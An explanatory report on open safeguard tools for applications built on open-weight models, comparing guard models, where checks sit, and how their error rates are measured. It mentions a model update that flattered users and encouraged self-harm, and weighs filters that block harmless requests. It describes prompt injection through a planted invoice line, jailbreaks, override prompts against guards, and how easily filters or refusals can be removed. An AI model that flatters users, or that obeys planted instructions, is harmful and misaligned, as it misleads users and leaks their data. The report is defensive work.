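# Open safeguard tools for applications built on open-weight language models: what they do, how they are tested, and how far they hold

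## The open model, the application and the people involved

Open safeguard tools are free programs and models that check the text going into and coming out of a language model. Developers add them to products that run on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Guard models label a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden under a policy, the written rules on what an application may handle. Other tools find personal data and passwords, or detect instructions planted in a document. Frameworks can run several of these checks together.

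A safeguard tool can be good at protecting the application that runs it and still do nothing to limit what other people do with the same weights, though the two are easy to confuse.

### What a download contains

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* separates closed from open-weight models by who controls access. People can use a closed model only through its developer's interface, so the developer can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who uses it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and share, and nobody can recall it after release.

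The model file is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two typical models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI compresses most of them to 4.25 bits each, which reduces the file to 60.8 GiB and lets the model run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. A developer copies the file to a server and starts a program that loads the numbers and continues each incoming text, one word fragment at a time.

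From then on, no message has to go to OpenAI. Much of the appeal for a bank is that its customers' documents can stay on its own machines. But OpenAI also cannot see what happens on those machines or fix a fault in copies that others already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the company's releases. After outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm in an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

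### Refusals inside the weights, checks outside them

The gpt-oss models come with some protection. After the main training on trillions of word fragments, OpenAI trained them further to refuse a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice, and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a forbidden answer anyway. This refusal training adjusts the same numbers that produce every other answer, so the refusals are part of the model file and work on any server without separate installation. They follow OpenAI's policy as it stood at release, which has no clause about a particular bank's ban on share tips or about which employee may see which account.

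An external check is a separate tool that receives a text from the application and returns a verdict, such as "forbidden" or "account number in line three". The application's own code then determines whether to block the text, mask the number (replace it with a label, a stand-in value or a blank), alert an employee or do nothing. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its open guard models, leaves it to developers how to use the verdicts, "if at all". The bank can replace one check with another in an afternoon without changing the main model. The bank, or anyone else who runs the model, can remove the check just as quickly.

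*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) therefore sorts safeguards by how much control over the model's surroundings they require. A check on requests and answers requires a lot of it. The bank has that control on its own servers. Neither the bank nor OpenAI has any control over a computer in somebody else's house, and this is why Casper and colleagues call external filters very valuable to release alongside a model and, in the same sentence, trivial for anyone with the model to disable. (Further training can strip out the refusals too, though that takes more than deleting a line of code.)

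The bank may need more than the model's refusals. OpenAI says that in some contexts developers and firms "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around the models that it serves itself. Test results also support adding safeguards. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), training against malicious attacks improved during 2025, but sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

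### A bank and four people

Suppose, then, that a bank runs an open-weight model as a customer assistant. The assistant reads account documents and can send email.

A customer types a question. The application combines the bank's standing instructions, the customer's message and any documents found by searching the bank's records into one text for the model. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as "send this email to this address". The model cannot send anything itself, so ordinary code reads the request, sends the email and adds the result to the text so that the model can continue. When the exchange is over, the application logs it, and months later the bank may train the model further on those logs. Four people matter to the safety of this arrangement.

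The *ordinary customer* asks why a fee appeared on her statement and pastes in her full card number because she thinks it will help. With too little checking, the number could end up in a log that dozens of employees can open. Too much checking could also harm her, if a crude filter blocked her report of a stolen card because it contained the word "fraud".

The *customer with bad intent* also has a valid login. He tries to persuade the assistant to show him someone else's statement or draft a scam letter in the bank's tone, and when one wording fails, he can try another.

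The *outsider* has no account and never writes to the assistant. He adds a sentence to an invoice telling whichever system processes it to email him the account details, then waits for an innocent customer to upload the file. This attack, called prompt injection, is dangerous here because the assistant can both read other people's text and send email. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper behind a framework from Meta, argues that agents in general (models that act through tools) take consequential steps based on unvetted web pages and emails, and that neither fine-tuning nor chatbot guardrails fully cover the risk.

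Training can partly protect against the outsider. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicting instructions by ranking system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, the assistant's own messages and tool outputs. An invoice that arrives as a tool result therefore has the lowest rank. But if the application pastes the invoice into the customer's message, the planted sentence gets the customer's rank. The models may also fail to follow the ranking, because training makes this behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

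The *stranger* downloads the same public weights and runs them at home, outside the bank's application. The bank's checks cannot catch anything she does, however good they are. Both customers and the outsider reach the model through the application, so a check there has some chance of catching what they do.

### Where a check can sit

A check on the request runs before the model processes the customer's message. This is the natural place to stop the customer with bad intent and to mask the card number that the ordinary customer pasted in. But the check covers only the request, so an innocent-looking question can still lead to an answer that the bank would never approve. If it inspects only the typed message, it also misses the outsider's invoice.

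Retrieved documents and tool results need their own check, both to find planted instructions and to keep out files that the assistant should not read. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) describes a tool for the second purpose. It labels an organisation's internal documents by sensitivity so that the search feeding the model can leave out the sensitive ones. When the labels are correct, this is more reliable than any detector of bad requests, because no prompt can extract a document that was never in the model's input.

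The response is the last point at which a problem can be caught before it reaches the customer. This includes tool requests, since an email this assistant sends is as much an output as text on the screen. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes an open guardrail framework for agents that divides risks between the request and the response. Five groups of threats belong to the request: injections and jailbreaks, malicious code, attempts to steal information, dangerous use of tools, and waste of computing resources. Two belong to the response: hazardous actions and leaks of sensitive data. The request can give reason to suspect a leak, but only the response shows whether one has happened.

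Timing matters more at this point than anywhere else. The same framework has a fast mode that takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per text, short enough to hold each message until the check finishes. OpenAI sometimes runs its own slower, reasoning-based checker in parallel with the conversation, so that users need not wait, and steps in afterwards if the checker finds something unsafe. The bank could do the same with a reply on a screen, which it can cut off or take back, but an email has to pass the check before it is sent.

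Logs and training data come last, and they are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong there. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) observes that exposure often happens at intake, when firms upload, index or retain raw documents, customer messages and troubleshooting logs without much scrutiny. Checking the logs leaves fewer places where a customer's card number is stored, and it keeps the card number out of training examples that could teach a later version of the model to repeat it. It does not prevent bad answers from the current model.

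### How the tools arrived

At first, the free tools covered only some of these positions. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (December 2023) introduced Llama Guard, an open classifier for requests and answers, and a set of cybersecurity tests for language models. It gave little attention to planted instructions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Announcing Purple Llama*, found only one mention of prompt injection, in the accompanying guide, and found its description wrong. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit with more than $27 million for its first four years, launched in February 2025. Its *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) promised free tools and hands-on technical help to organisations of all sizes, starting with child safety. That April, Meta released a version of Llama Guard that covers text and images in one model, improved its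 detector of jailbreaks and injections, and introduced LlamaFirewall to coordinate several checks. Meta's *Llama Protections* now brings these tools together. In October 2025, OpenAI released guard models that take the developer's own written policy as an input, so developers can change the policy without retraining the model. On 22 April 2026, the company added an open model that finds and masks personal data, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reported.

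### Counting hits and misses

A check can let through something it should have stopped, or stop something it should have let through. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 requests in a day, 100 of them harmful under the bank's policy, and that a check on the request produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
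| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful requests that the check finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the *miss rate*. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are deserved, 90 of 288, or about 31%. *F1* combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

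F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 46% in this case.

Even with a false positive rate of 2%, more than two thirds of the flags fall on people who did nothing wrong, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the same check at the same rates catches 90 harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 harmless ones. Precision rises to 98% and F1 to 94%, although the check has not improved. A published F1 score is therefore of little use to the bank unless it knows what share of the test items were harmful. Recall and the false positive rate do carry over, provided that the bank's requests resemble those in the test.

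F1 also gives both kinds of error the same weight, though they matter equally in few applications. For its tool that masks personal data, OpenAI reports 94.04% precision, 98.04% recall and an F1 of 96% on a public benchmark. About 6 in 100 of the maskings were unnecessary, and about 2 in 100 of the sensitive items stayed in the text. Swapping the precision and recall figures would leave F1 unchanged but roughly triple the number of sensitive items missed. A bank would much rather mask a few harmless dates than leave that many more account numbers visible.

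Many checks return a score instead of a yes or no, and the developer chooses the cut-off. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* describes one that scores each text between zero and one. Setting the cut-off to flag more texts raises both recall and the false positive rate, so either figure is hard to judge without the other. The games platform Roblox gives 61% recall at a 1% false positive rate for its voice chat classifier, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. At the bank, a check with those rates would catch 61 of the day's 100 harmful requests and stop 99 harmless ones.

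## How guard models judge requests and answers

A guard model is usually itself a language model, trained to output a verdict rather than hold a conversation. Guards differ mainly in whether the policy comes from the training examples, the text supplied each time the guard runs, or both. Meta's Llama Guard is the easiest to explain first because each of the other designs changes one of its steps.

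### One exchange through Llama Guard

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, on requests and answers that Meta's in-house experts had labelled. Each time it runs, the guard receives a prompt with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's or the assistant's messages, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions of what each forbids and permits, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, after "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

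In their worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from the zoo. When the instruction names the user as the one to assess, the correct output is "safe". When it names the assistant, the correct output is "unsafe" followed by "O3", the code for criminal planning on that list. The same model makes both judgments, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

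The list has since grown to 14 categories in a later version, which Meta describes in *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added the fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters (tools that a model uses to run programs).

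Three of these categories matter most to the bank. Non-violent crimes (S2) include fraud, scams and money laundering. Specialised advice (S6) covers financial, medical and legal advice. Privacy (S7) covers non-public personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. If the customer with bad intent asks for a scam letter in the bank's tone, the guard should output "unsafe" and "S2".

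The application still has to turn that text into a decision. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes an open library that searches the generated text for the word "unsafe", then matches any category codes to their names. The bank's code could then send a message marked S2 to the fraud team and answer one marked S6 with a polite standard reply.

### From one word to a score

A language model does not simply pick its next word. It assigns a probability to every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program picks one. In the original Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the whole yes-or-no verdict depends on the first token of the output. Meta uses the probability of "unsafe" at that point as the score:

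s = P(first token is "unsafe" | instruction, categories, conversation)

Before it computes probabilities, the model gives each token a raw number, z. If training has left practically no probability for any other first word, the score depends only on the raw numbers for the two verdicts:

s ≈ exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If a message produces a raw number of 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", its score is about 0.27. A program that picks the more likely word prints "safe", which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. If the bank sets its cut-off at 0.2 instead, it flags the same message. It might well use 0.2 for emails and keep 0.5 for replies on the screen.

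The score ranks messages by how strongly they resemble what the guard learned to classify as unsafe. A score of 0.27 does not mean that 27 of every 100 messages with that score break the rules. The bank can find a sensible cut-off only by labelling a sample of its own traffic and counting the errors at several settings. Some software, such as Mozilla.ai's library, returns the Llama Guard verdict without a score, so the bank would have to change the code to move the cut-off.

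The first token can also give a score for a single category. Inan and colleagues put only that category in the prompt and again use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Scoring 14 categories this way requires 14 runs.

### Why the guard needs the request to judge the answer

Llama Guard reads an answer together with the request, because the same answer can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. "The second one, because it sounds more urgent" is harmless if a shopkeeper has asked which of two payment reminders to send, but it helps a customer with bad intent commit fraud if he has asked which of two fake bank messages would frighten a pensioner more. A guard given only the answer would have to reach the same verdict in both cases.

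It still treats them as separate tasks. Inan and colleagues argue that users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it, a difference that the moderation services available in 2023 ignored. Their data support the separation. Among 13,997 pairs, the experts marked 6,769 requests and 7,447 answers as unsafe, so at least 678 harmless requests must have received a harmful answer. (The answers came from an internal Llama model, and the team deliberately collected a mix of cooperation and refusal, so the proportion says little about any finished product.)

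Checking both the request and the answer takes two runs of the guard model, and the second has more text to process. The bank also has to choose how to handle borderline requests. A customer who asks how card scammers operate may be a worried victim or someone who wants to learn the scam. The bank can block the question, or let the model respond and then check the answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, suggests that test sets reflect both approaches, which would explain why guards and test sets disagree more about requests than about answers.

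### Categories chosen by the guard's maker

Fixed categories save the developer work. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) presents guards built on its Gemma 2 models, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, that check both requests and answers for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Google trained them mainly on synthetic examples. These four categories may be close to what the operator of a discussion forum wants, but they leave out a lot that the bank needs, because none explicitly covers fraud or financial advice.

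OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, calls ShieldGemma and Llama Guard "prebaked" models, with built-in definitions of what counts as unsafe. That is slightly unfair to Llama Guard, since its categories are in the prompt, where a developer can edit them. Meta trained the original model to judge only by the categories in the prompt. In some training examples, Meta removed the categories that the text violated and changed the correct verdict to "safe". It also shuffled the category numbers to stop the model from memorising them.

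Inan and colleagues tested whether editing the prompt could adapt Llama Guard to a new policy, using a moderation dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs, with 1 as a perfect score. Llama Guard reached 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation service. The guard therefore does respond to a new policy, though the new category names alone made little difference. The score was already high without any adaptation, so the two policies probably overlap a good deal. These figures do not show that the guard could learn from a prompt a rule with no counterpart in Meta's training examples, such as a bank's rule against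 comparing mortgages with a competitor's.

Some categories also require knowledge that the guard may lack. Recognising defamation, for example, requires knowing that a claim about a living person is false. Meta names intellectual property and elections as similar cases, and advises using more complex systems for such cases when the stakes are high. Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages, including Hindi and Thai.

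Meta recommends deploying Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 but warns that the pairing may increase refusals of harmless requests. The recommendation covers only that main model, so a bank that runs another company's open model has to test the combination itself. Llama Guard 4, the version for text and images, has 12 billion parameters and takes more effort to install. Mozilla.ai's library leaves it out because the model depends on image-processing software that the library does not include, and the library's interface accepts only text.

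### Labelling an answer while the model writes it

Llama Guard judges an answer once it is complete. Most chat applications show the text as the model produces it, so the user may have read the whole answer before the verdict arrives. The application could hold the text back, or run the guard repeatedly on the unfinished answer, but repeated checks take much more computation. If the guard checks a 640-token answer after every 32 tokens, it runs 20 times, starting from the beginning each time, and processes a total of 6,720 tokens of answer instead of 640.

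The Qwen Team built the Stream version of Qwen3Guard to avoid rereading the whole answer for each new token. It adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a language model, one for the request and one for the answer. As each new token arrives, the guard updates its internal state, and the answer classifier outputs probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", along with a category. The guard flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

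Training such a guard requires knowing where an answer turns bad, and people rarely agree on the exact word. The team generated these labels automatically:

1. Cut a harmful answer off after a given token and let several language models continue it many times.
2. Have the ordinary, whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard judge every completed text. If at least 85% come out as unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate.
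3. Ask a much larger model whether the text up to that point is already unsafe, without guessing at what follows. This corrects for models that would have drifted into harmful content from a harmless beginning.
4. Take the first token that passes both tests as the boundary, and give it and everything after it the label of the whole answer.

Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. Models that reason before they answer are harder to monitor because their written reasoning is long and loosely structured. On 569 samples that included such reasoning, the guard found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

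Warning earlier makes the guard somewhat less accurate, because it has to judge an answer without its ending. On average, it scores around two F1 points lower than the version that judges the whole answer. Even when the alarm comes within the first bad sentence, the customer may already have read half of that sentence. The bank may accept that for a reply on the screen, but an email has to wait for the full check anyway.

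The "controversial" label is useful even without streaming. To create it, the team trained a strict and a permissive model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then gave the label to texts on which the two disagreed. Developers can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The right choice depends heavily on whose policy counts as correct. On requests from Aegis, a public test set, the 8-billion-parameter guard has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, the same guard has an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

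### A guard that reads the developer's policy

As OpenAI explains, people train a conventional classifier by labeling thousands of examples according to written rules. The classifier infers the rules from the labels and is never given the policy itself. If the bank changes a rule, somebody must relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer puts the policy in the system message and the text to judge in the user message. The model first reasons about how the rules apply, in a channel that the application can hide from customers. It then answers in the format the policy specifies, which can be a bare 0 or 1, the number of the violated rule, or a verdict with a short justification. A low, medium or high effort setting controls how much it reasons. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal model, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts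 that matched those of human experts on policy-labelling tasks.

The user guide recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and short examples of borderline cases. Words such as "generally" and "usually" make errors more likely. The guard can produce reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but OpenAI's early tests suggest that 400 to 600 tokens work best.

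Suppose that the bank begins with only three sentences:

> The assistant must not recommend buying, selling or keeping a particular share, fund or currency. It may explain how the bank's own products work, including their fees and risks. A request violates this policy if it asks for such a recommendation, and an answer violates it if it gives one.

A customer then writes: "I have £5,000 in my savings account. Would your Growth Fund be a better place for it?"

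Llama Guard 3 has no rule about funds. Its nearest category is specialised advice (S6), which Meta defines as responses that contain such advice. The customer's message contains none, so "safe" is a plausible verdict, perhaps with a score of 0.35 (an invented figure, as are the outcomes that follow). The bank can see from the score that the message is somewhat suspicious, but not why. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would flag the message, but might also flag questions about what the fund charges, which the bank expressly allows. If the assistant then recommends the fund, its answer does contain advice, so a verdict of "unsafe" and "S6" from the check on the answer would be much better supported.

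The policy-reading guard applies the bank's own policy. The first and third sentences point to a violation, because the Growth Fund is a particular fund and the customer wants to know whether moving money into it would be better. But the second sentence allows explanations of fees and risks, and the question could be read as a request for one. The guard could reasonably reach either verdict. It also gives the bank a written argument showing which sentence led to the verdict. The bank can then add a fourth sentence saying that asking which product suits the customer's own money counts as asking for a recommendation, and the new rule applies from the next message on.

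Even then, the bank does not have to block the message. It could tell the assistant to explain both products without recommending either. It would then block only an answer that recommends one.

However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the two gpt-oss-safeguard models warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy. An auditor at the bank can use the reasoning as a lead, but not as proof that the guard applied the rule correctly.

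A second weakness is that a customer with bad intent may write a message designed to get past the guard. OpenAI tested how often its guard models obey a system message when a user message tries to override it and make them produce a forbidden phrase. The larger guard obeyed the system message in 72.8% of cases and the smaller in 51.2%, both lower than the ordinary gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made them. OpenAI considers this less important in a guard than in a chatbot, because end users should not be talking to a guard directly. At the bank, however, every message the guard reads comes from someone outside. The test used the models as chatbots, so its percentages do not apply to classification, but the bank should include hostile messages in its own trials. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may also be open to prompt injection.

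### OpenAI's results, and what 46.3% means

OpenAI tested its guard models in three ways. In an internal test, it gave them several policies at once and counted a text as correctly judged only if the verdicts matched the reference labels under every policy. The other two tests measured F1 on public datasets: a moderation set OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to an open-source chatbot.

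| Model | Right on all policies at once | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A guard that is wrong more than half the time sounds useless, but the first column does not mean that. If a text comes with ten policies and the guard judges nine of them correctly, it gets no credit. Let p be the chance of a correct verdict under one policy, k the number of policies, and suppose (unrealistically) that errors are independent. Then the chance of a perfect set is

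p^k

OpenAI does not report k. A result of 46.3% would correspond to about 92.6% accuracy on each policy if k were 10, and about 85.7% if k were 5. Neither figure is an estimate of the true rate, because errors tend to cluster on difficult texts.

The measure also makes differences between models look larger. With ten policies, the three-point gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-5-thinking is less than one point per policy, and the internal model leads by about one. Even so, an open model that a bank can run itself did slightly better at this task than OpenAI's much larger general model of the time. The gain over gpt-oss-120b, nearly 14 points on the strict measure, is better evidence that the special training worked, since the two models are the same size.

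The strict measure leaves out details that matter more to the bank. It does not separate missed violations from false alarms or give results for individual policies. The guard's lead is weaker on the public tests, where gpt-5-thinking scores higher on ToxicChat and the smaller guard does as well as the larger one on both sets. All the figures come from OpenAI, and the first column relies on internal labels that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI found that each additional policy reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. An application developer can test this fairly easily by running the smaller guard with one policy, then with several.

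OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from a policy. This makes sense for rules that don't change, because thousands of decided cases contain distinctions that nobody thought to write down, and a classifier can learn them. The bank has no such cases for the investment-advice rule it wrote this morning, but it may have years of them for card fraud, where a dedicated classifier could be the better choice.

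Reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of all computing for safety reasoning. It limits the load by having small, fast classifiers select the texts that Safety Reasoner examines.

### Scoring many categories in one pass

On 6 October 2026, PolicyLM-1.7B joined the collection of open safety models that ROOST maintains with developers. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) introduce this newer design, a model from the company Musubi with 1.7 billion parameters, in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. It reads the developer's policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, but gives each category a score between 0 and 1 in one pass through the text, without writing reasoning or a verdict. They present it as fast enough for live chat, where generative guards can take seconds per check.

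The hosting company Baseten explains the mechanism in *PolicyLM-1B*, its description of an earlier, smaller version. The input is a single string that contains a brief task description, the categories and the text to judge, with a special marker in front of each category. After the model has processed the string, the scorer converts the model's internal state at each marker into a probability. Three categories can therefore be scored in one run, whereas the one-category method for Llama Guard would need three. Musubi calls the approach schema-conditioned classification, a term that also appears in the title of *GLiGuard*, a May 2026 research paper by Zaratiana and colleagues.

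The bank could supply "investment recommendations", "requests for another customer's data" and "scam letters" as custom categories, each with a line or two of rules. The 1B model's raw scores for custom categories bunch up at the low end, so a cut-off of 0.5 would miss too much. Musubi supplies a default of 0.115 for custom policies and a higher cut-off of 0.435 for developers who want fewer false alarms. For the model's built-in list of harms, the corresponding values are 0.46 and 0.59. At the default settings, a score of 0.3 would therefore count as a violation under a custom policy but as harmless under the built-in one. These cut-offs are for the 1B model and may not suit the 1.7B version.

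The policy and the content also share a smaller limit of 2,048 tokens, so a long policy leaves less room for the customer's message, and the bank would have to split up long documents.

The 1B model is fast, but according to Baseten it decides mostly from the content and does not read each clause closely, so changing one rule may not change the verdict. The bank's fourth sentence could settle the Growth Fund question for gpt-oss-safeguard but might have no effect on the 1B model. Musubi recommends applying policies as a whole and sending flags to a person or a stronger model for review before anything as serious as a ban. The bank can test in an afternoon whether the larger model follows single clauses more reliably, by adding the sentence and scoring the same messages again.

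## How well guard models do in tests

Suppose the bank's assistant now handles 100,000 messages a day, 500 of which break the bank's policy, and the bank checks every message with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured a false positive rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5% for this guard. At those rates, it catches about 328 harmful messages a day, misses 172 and flags 4,776 harmless ones. Reviewers must open 5,104 flagged messages to find the 328 harmful ones, so only about 6% of the flags are correct.

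The calculation works for any guard. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, m the miss rate and a the false positive rate, then

precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a)

On Hu's test, where half the items are harmful, the same two error rates give a precision of 93%. To get half its flags right and still catch as many harmful messages, the bank would need a false positive rate of about 0.33%, roughly a fifteenth of the measured rate.

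The bank's own rates will differ from these. Test sets contain many harmless items chosen because they look dangerous, while most customers ask about fees and lost cards. The bank's false positive rate may therefore well be lower. If it were 1%, about a quarter of the flags would be correct. The miss rate is harder to guess because it depends on what the bank's few hostile customers write.

### Guards and general models on the same items

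Hu, a university researcher with no guard of their own in the comparison, took about 200 items from each of seven public test sets and reduced every label to "flag" or "do not flag". Half the items were harmful. Six general open-weight models classified the items by choosing between two options, while four guards used their own formats. Hu did not test the guards on one set, about everyday morals, because it falls outside their purpose. The last three columns below apply the measured rates to the bank's 100,000 messages.

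| | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmful caught, of 500 | Harmless flagged, of 99,500 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 328 | 4,776 | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 249 | 3,781 | 6.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 446 | 13,035 | 3.3% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 417 | 18,607 | 2.2% |
| Average of six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 409 | 32,736 | 1.2% |

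All four guards raise fewer false alarms than the average general model, but two of them miss far more harmful items. ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four kinds of harm and the test covers many more. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, has the best balance between false alarms and misses, but its training data overlap with one of the test sets, as do those of NVIDIA's Aegis.

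The last row does not describe an actual model. On the full seven sets, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 84.8% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54.1% of the harmful ones. The largest of the six, Qwen2.5-32B, had a false positive rate of about 20% and a miss rate of about 9% on the sets that the guards also judged. So a big general model can rival a small guard, though it costs more to run. General models can also be inconsistent in this role. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 switched between flagging too much and flagging too little in four of the six cases tested.

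Which guard suits the bank depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu expresses this as a cost:

R = (1 − π)a + πλm

Here λ is the number of false alarms that would do as much damage as one miss. With 500 harmful messages in 100,000, WildGuard costs less than Llama Guard 3 only if λ is above about 70. The bank could plausibly accept that for an email that might carry account details to a stranger. It would hardly accept it for rude language. (Hu tested each guard at its default setting. A lower cut-off might bring Llama Guard 3 closer to WildGuard's results.)

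A bank could also have people decide the cases the model is unsure about. This works only if the model is least confident where it makes mistakes. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Gemma 2 9B was least confident, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. For OLMo 2 it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because OLMo 2 was confident about many of its errors. Setting aside half would also mean having people read 50,000 of every 100,000 messages, which no bank will do.

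### Two companies test their own guards

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) is the widest comparison of 2026. It covers 35 open guards on 19 groups of tests and gives detailed results for fifteen of the guards. The three researchers work for HiveTraceLab, which has an interest in the results because it makes the guard in the title, a small model of 0.6 billion parameters for Russian and English. To their credit, they ran every rival themselves, each with its published prompt format, instead of copying scores from other reports.

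HiveTraceLab's overall score is the geometric mean of the results for the 19 groups, with 1 as the best possible score. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B leads with 0.764, followed by SingGuard-2B with 0.755 and HiveTraceLab's own guard with 0.743. Llama Guard 3 8B reaches 0.663, and the newer, larger Llama Guard 4 only 0.631. Three of the groups are test sets that HiveTraceLab wrote and used during development. The company reports that without them, its guard drops from third place to fifth. Each guard ran only once, and the gap between third and fourth place is about 0.001, so the exact order means little. The difference in speed is more substantial. HiveTraceLab's guard takes 14.3 milliseconds per text, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard takes 152.7 on the same setup.

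The test run also shows that a single score can be very misleading. On the English part of the XSafety set, the three guards with the highest F1 scores flagged at least 97.5% of the harmless items as unsafe. Seven of the 19 groups contain no harmless items, so a program that always printed "unsafe" would get a perfect score on them.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) test their guard only on answers. The guard, from the company Astroware AI, has 0.8 billion parameters and scores each token as the main model produces it. On six English test sets with 12,347 answers in total, its average F1 is 83.63, compared with 83.57 for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard that wait for the whole answer.

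That lead of 0.06 points is unreliable. The team copied the rivals' scores from other reports and chose its own guard's cut-offs on the same six test sets it used for scoring. When it chose the cut-offs on one half of each set and measured on the other, the guard averaged 83.3, just below Qwen3Guard. Even that score is probably too high, because the team had studied the guard's errors on these test sets and written new training examples to correct them, although it kept the test items themselves out of the training data. The result is still useful to a bank with little hardware, because a very small guard came close to much larger ones while judging answers before they were complete.

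The average also combines very different scores. HaloGuard scores 96.4 on the HarmBench test set, where the best rival scores 88.2. On WildGuardTest, it scores 71.9 and misses 30.1% of the harmful answers.

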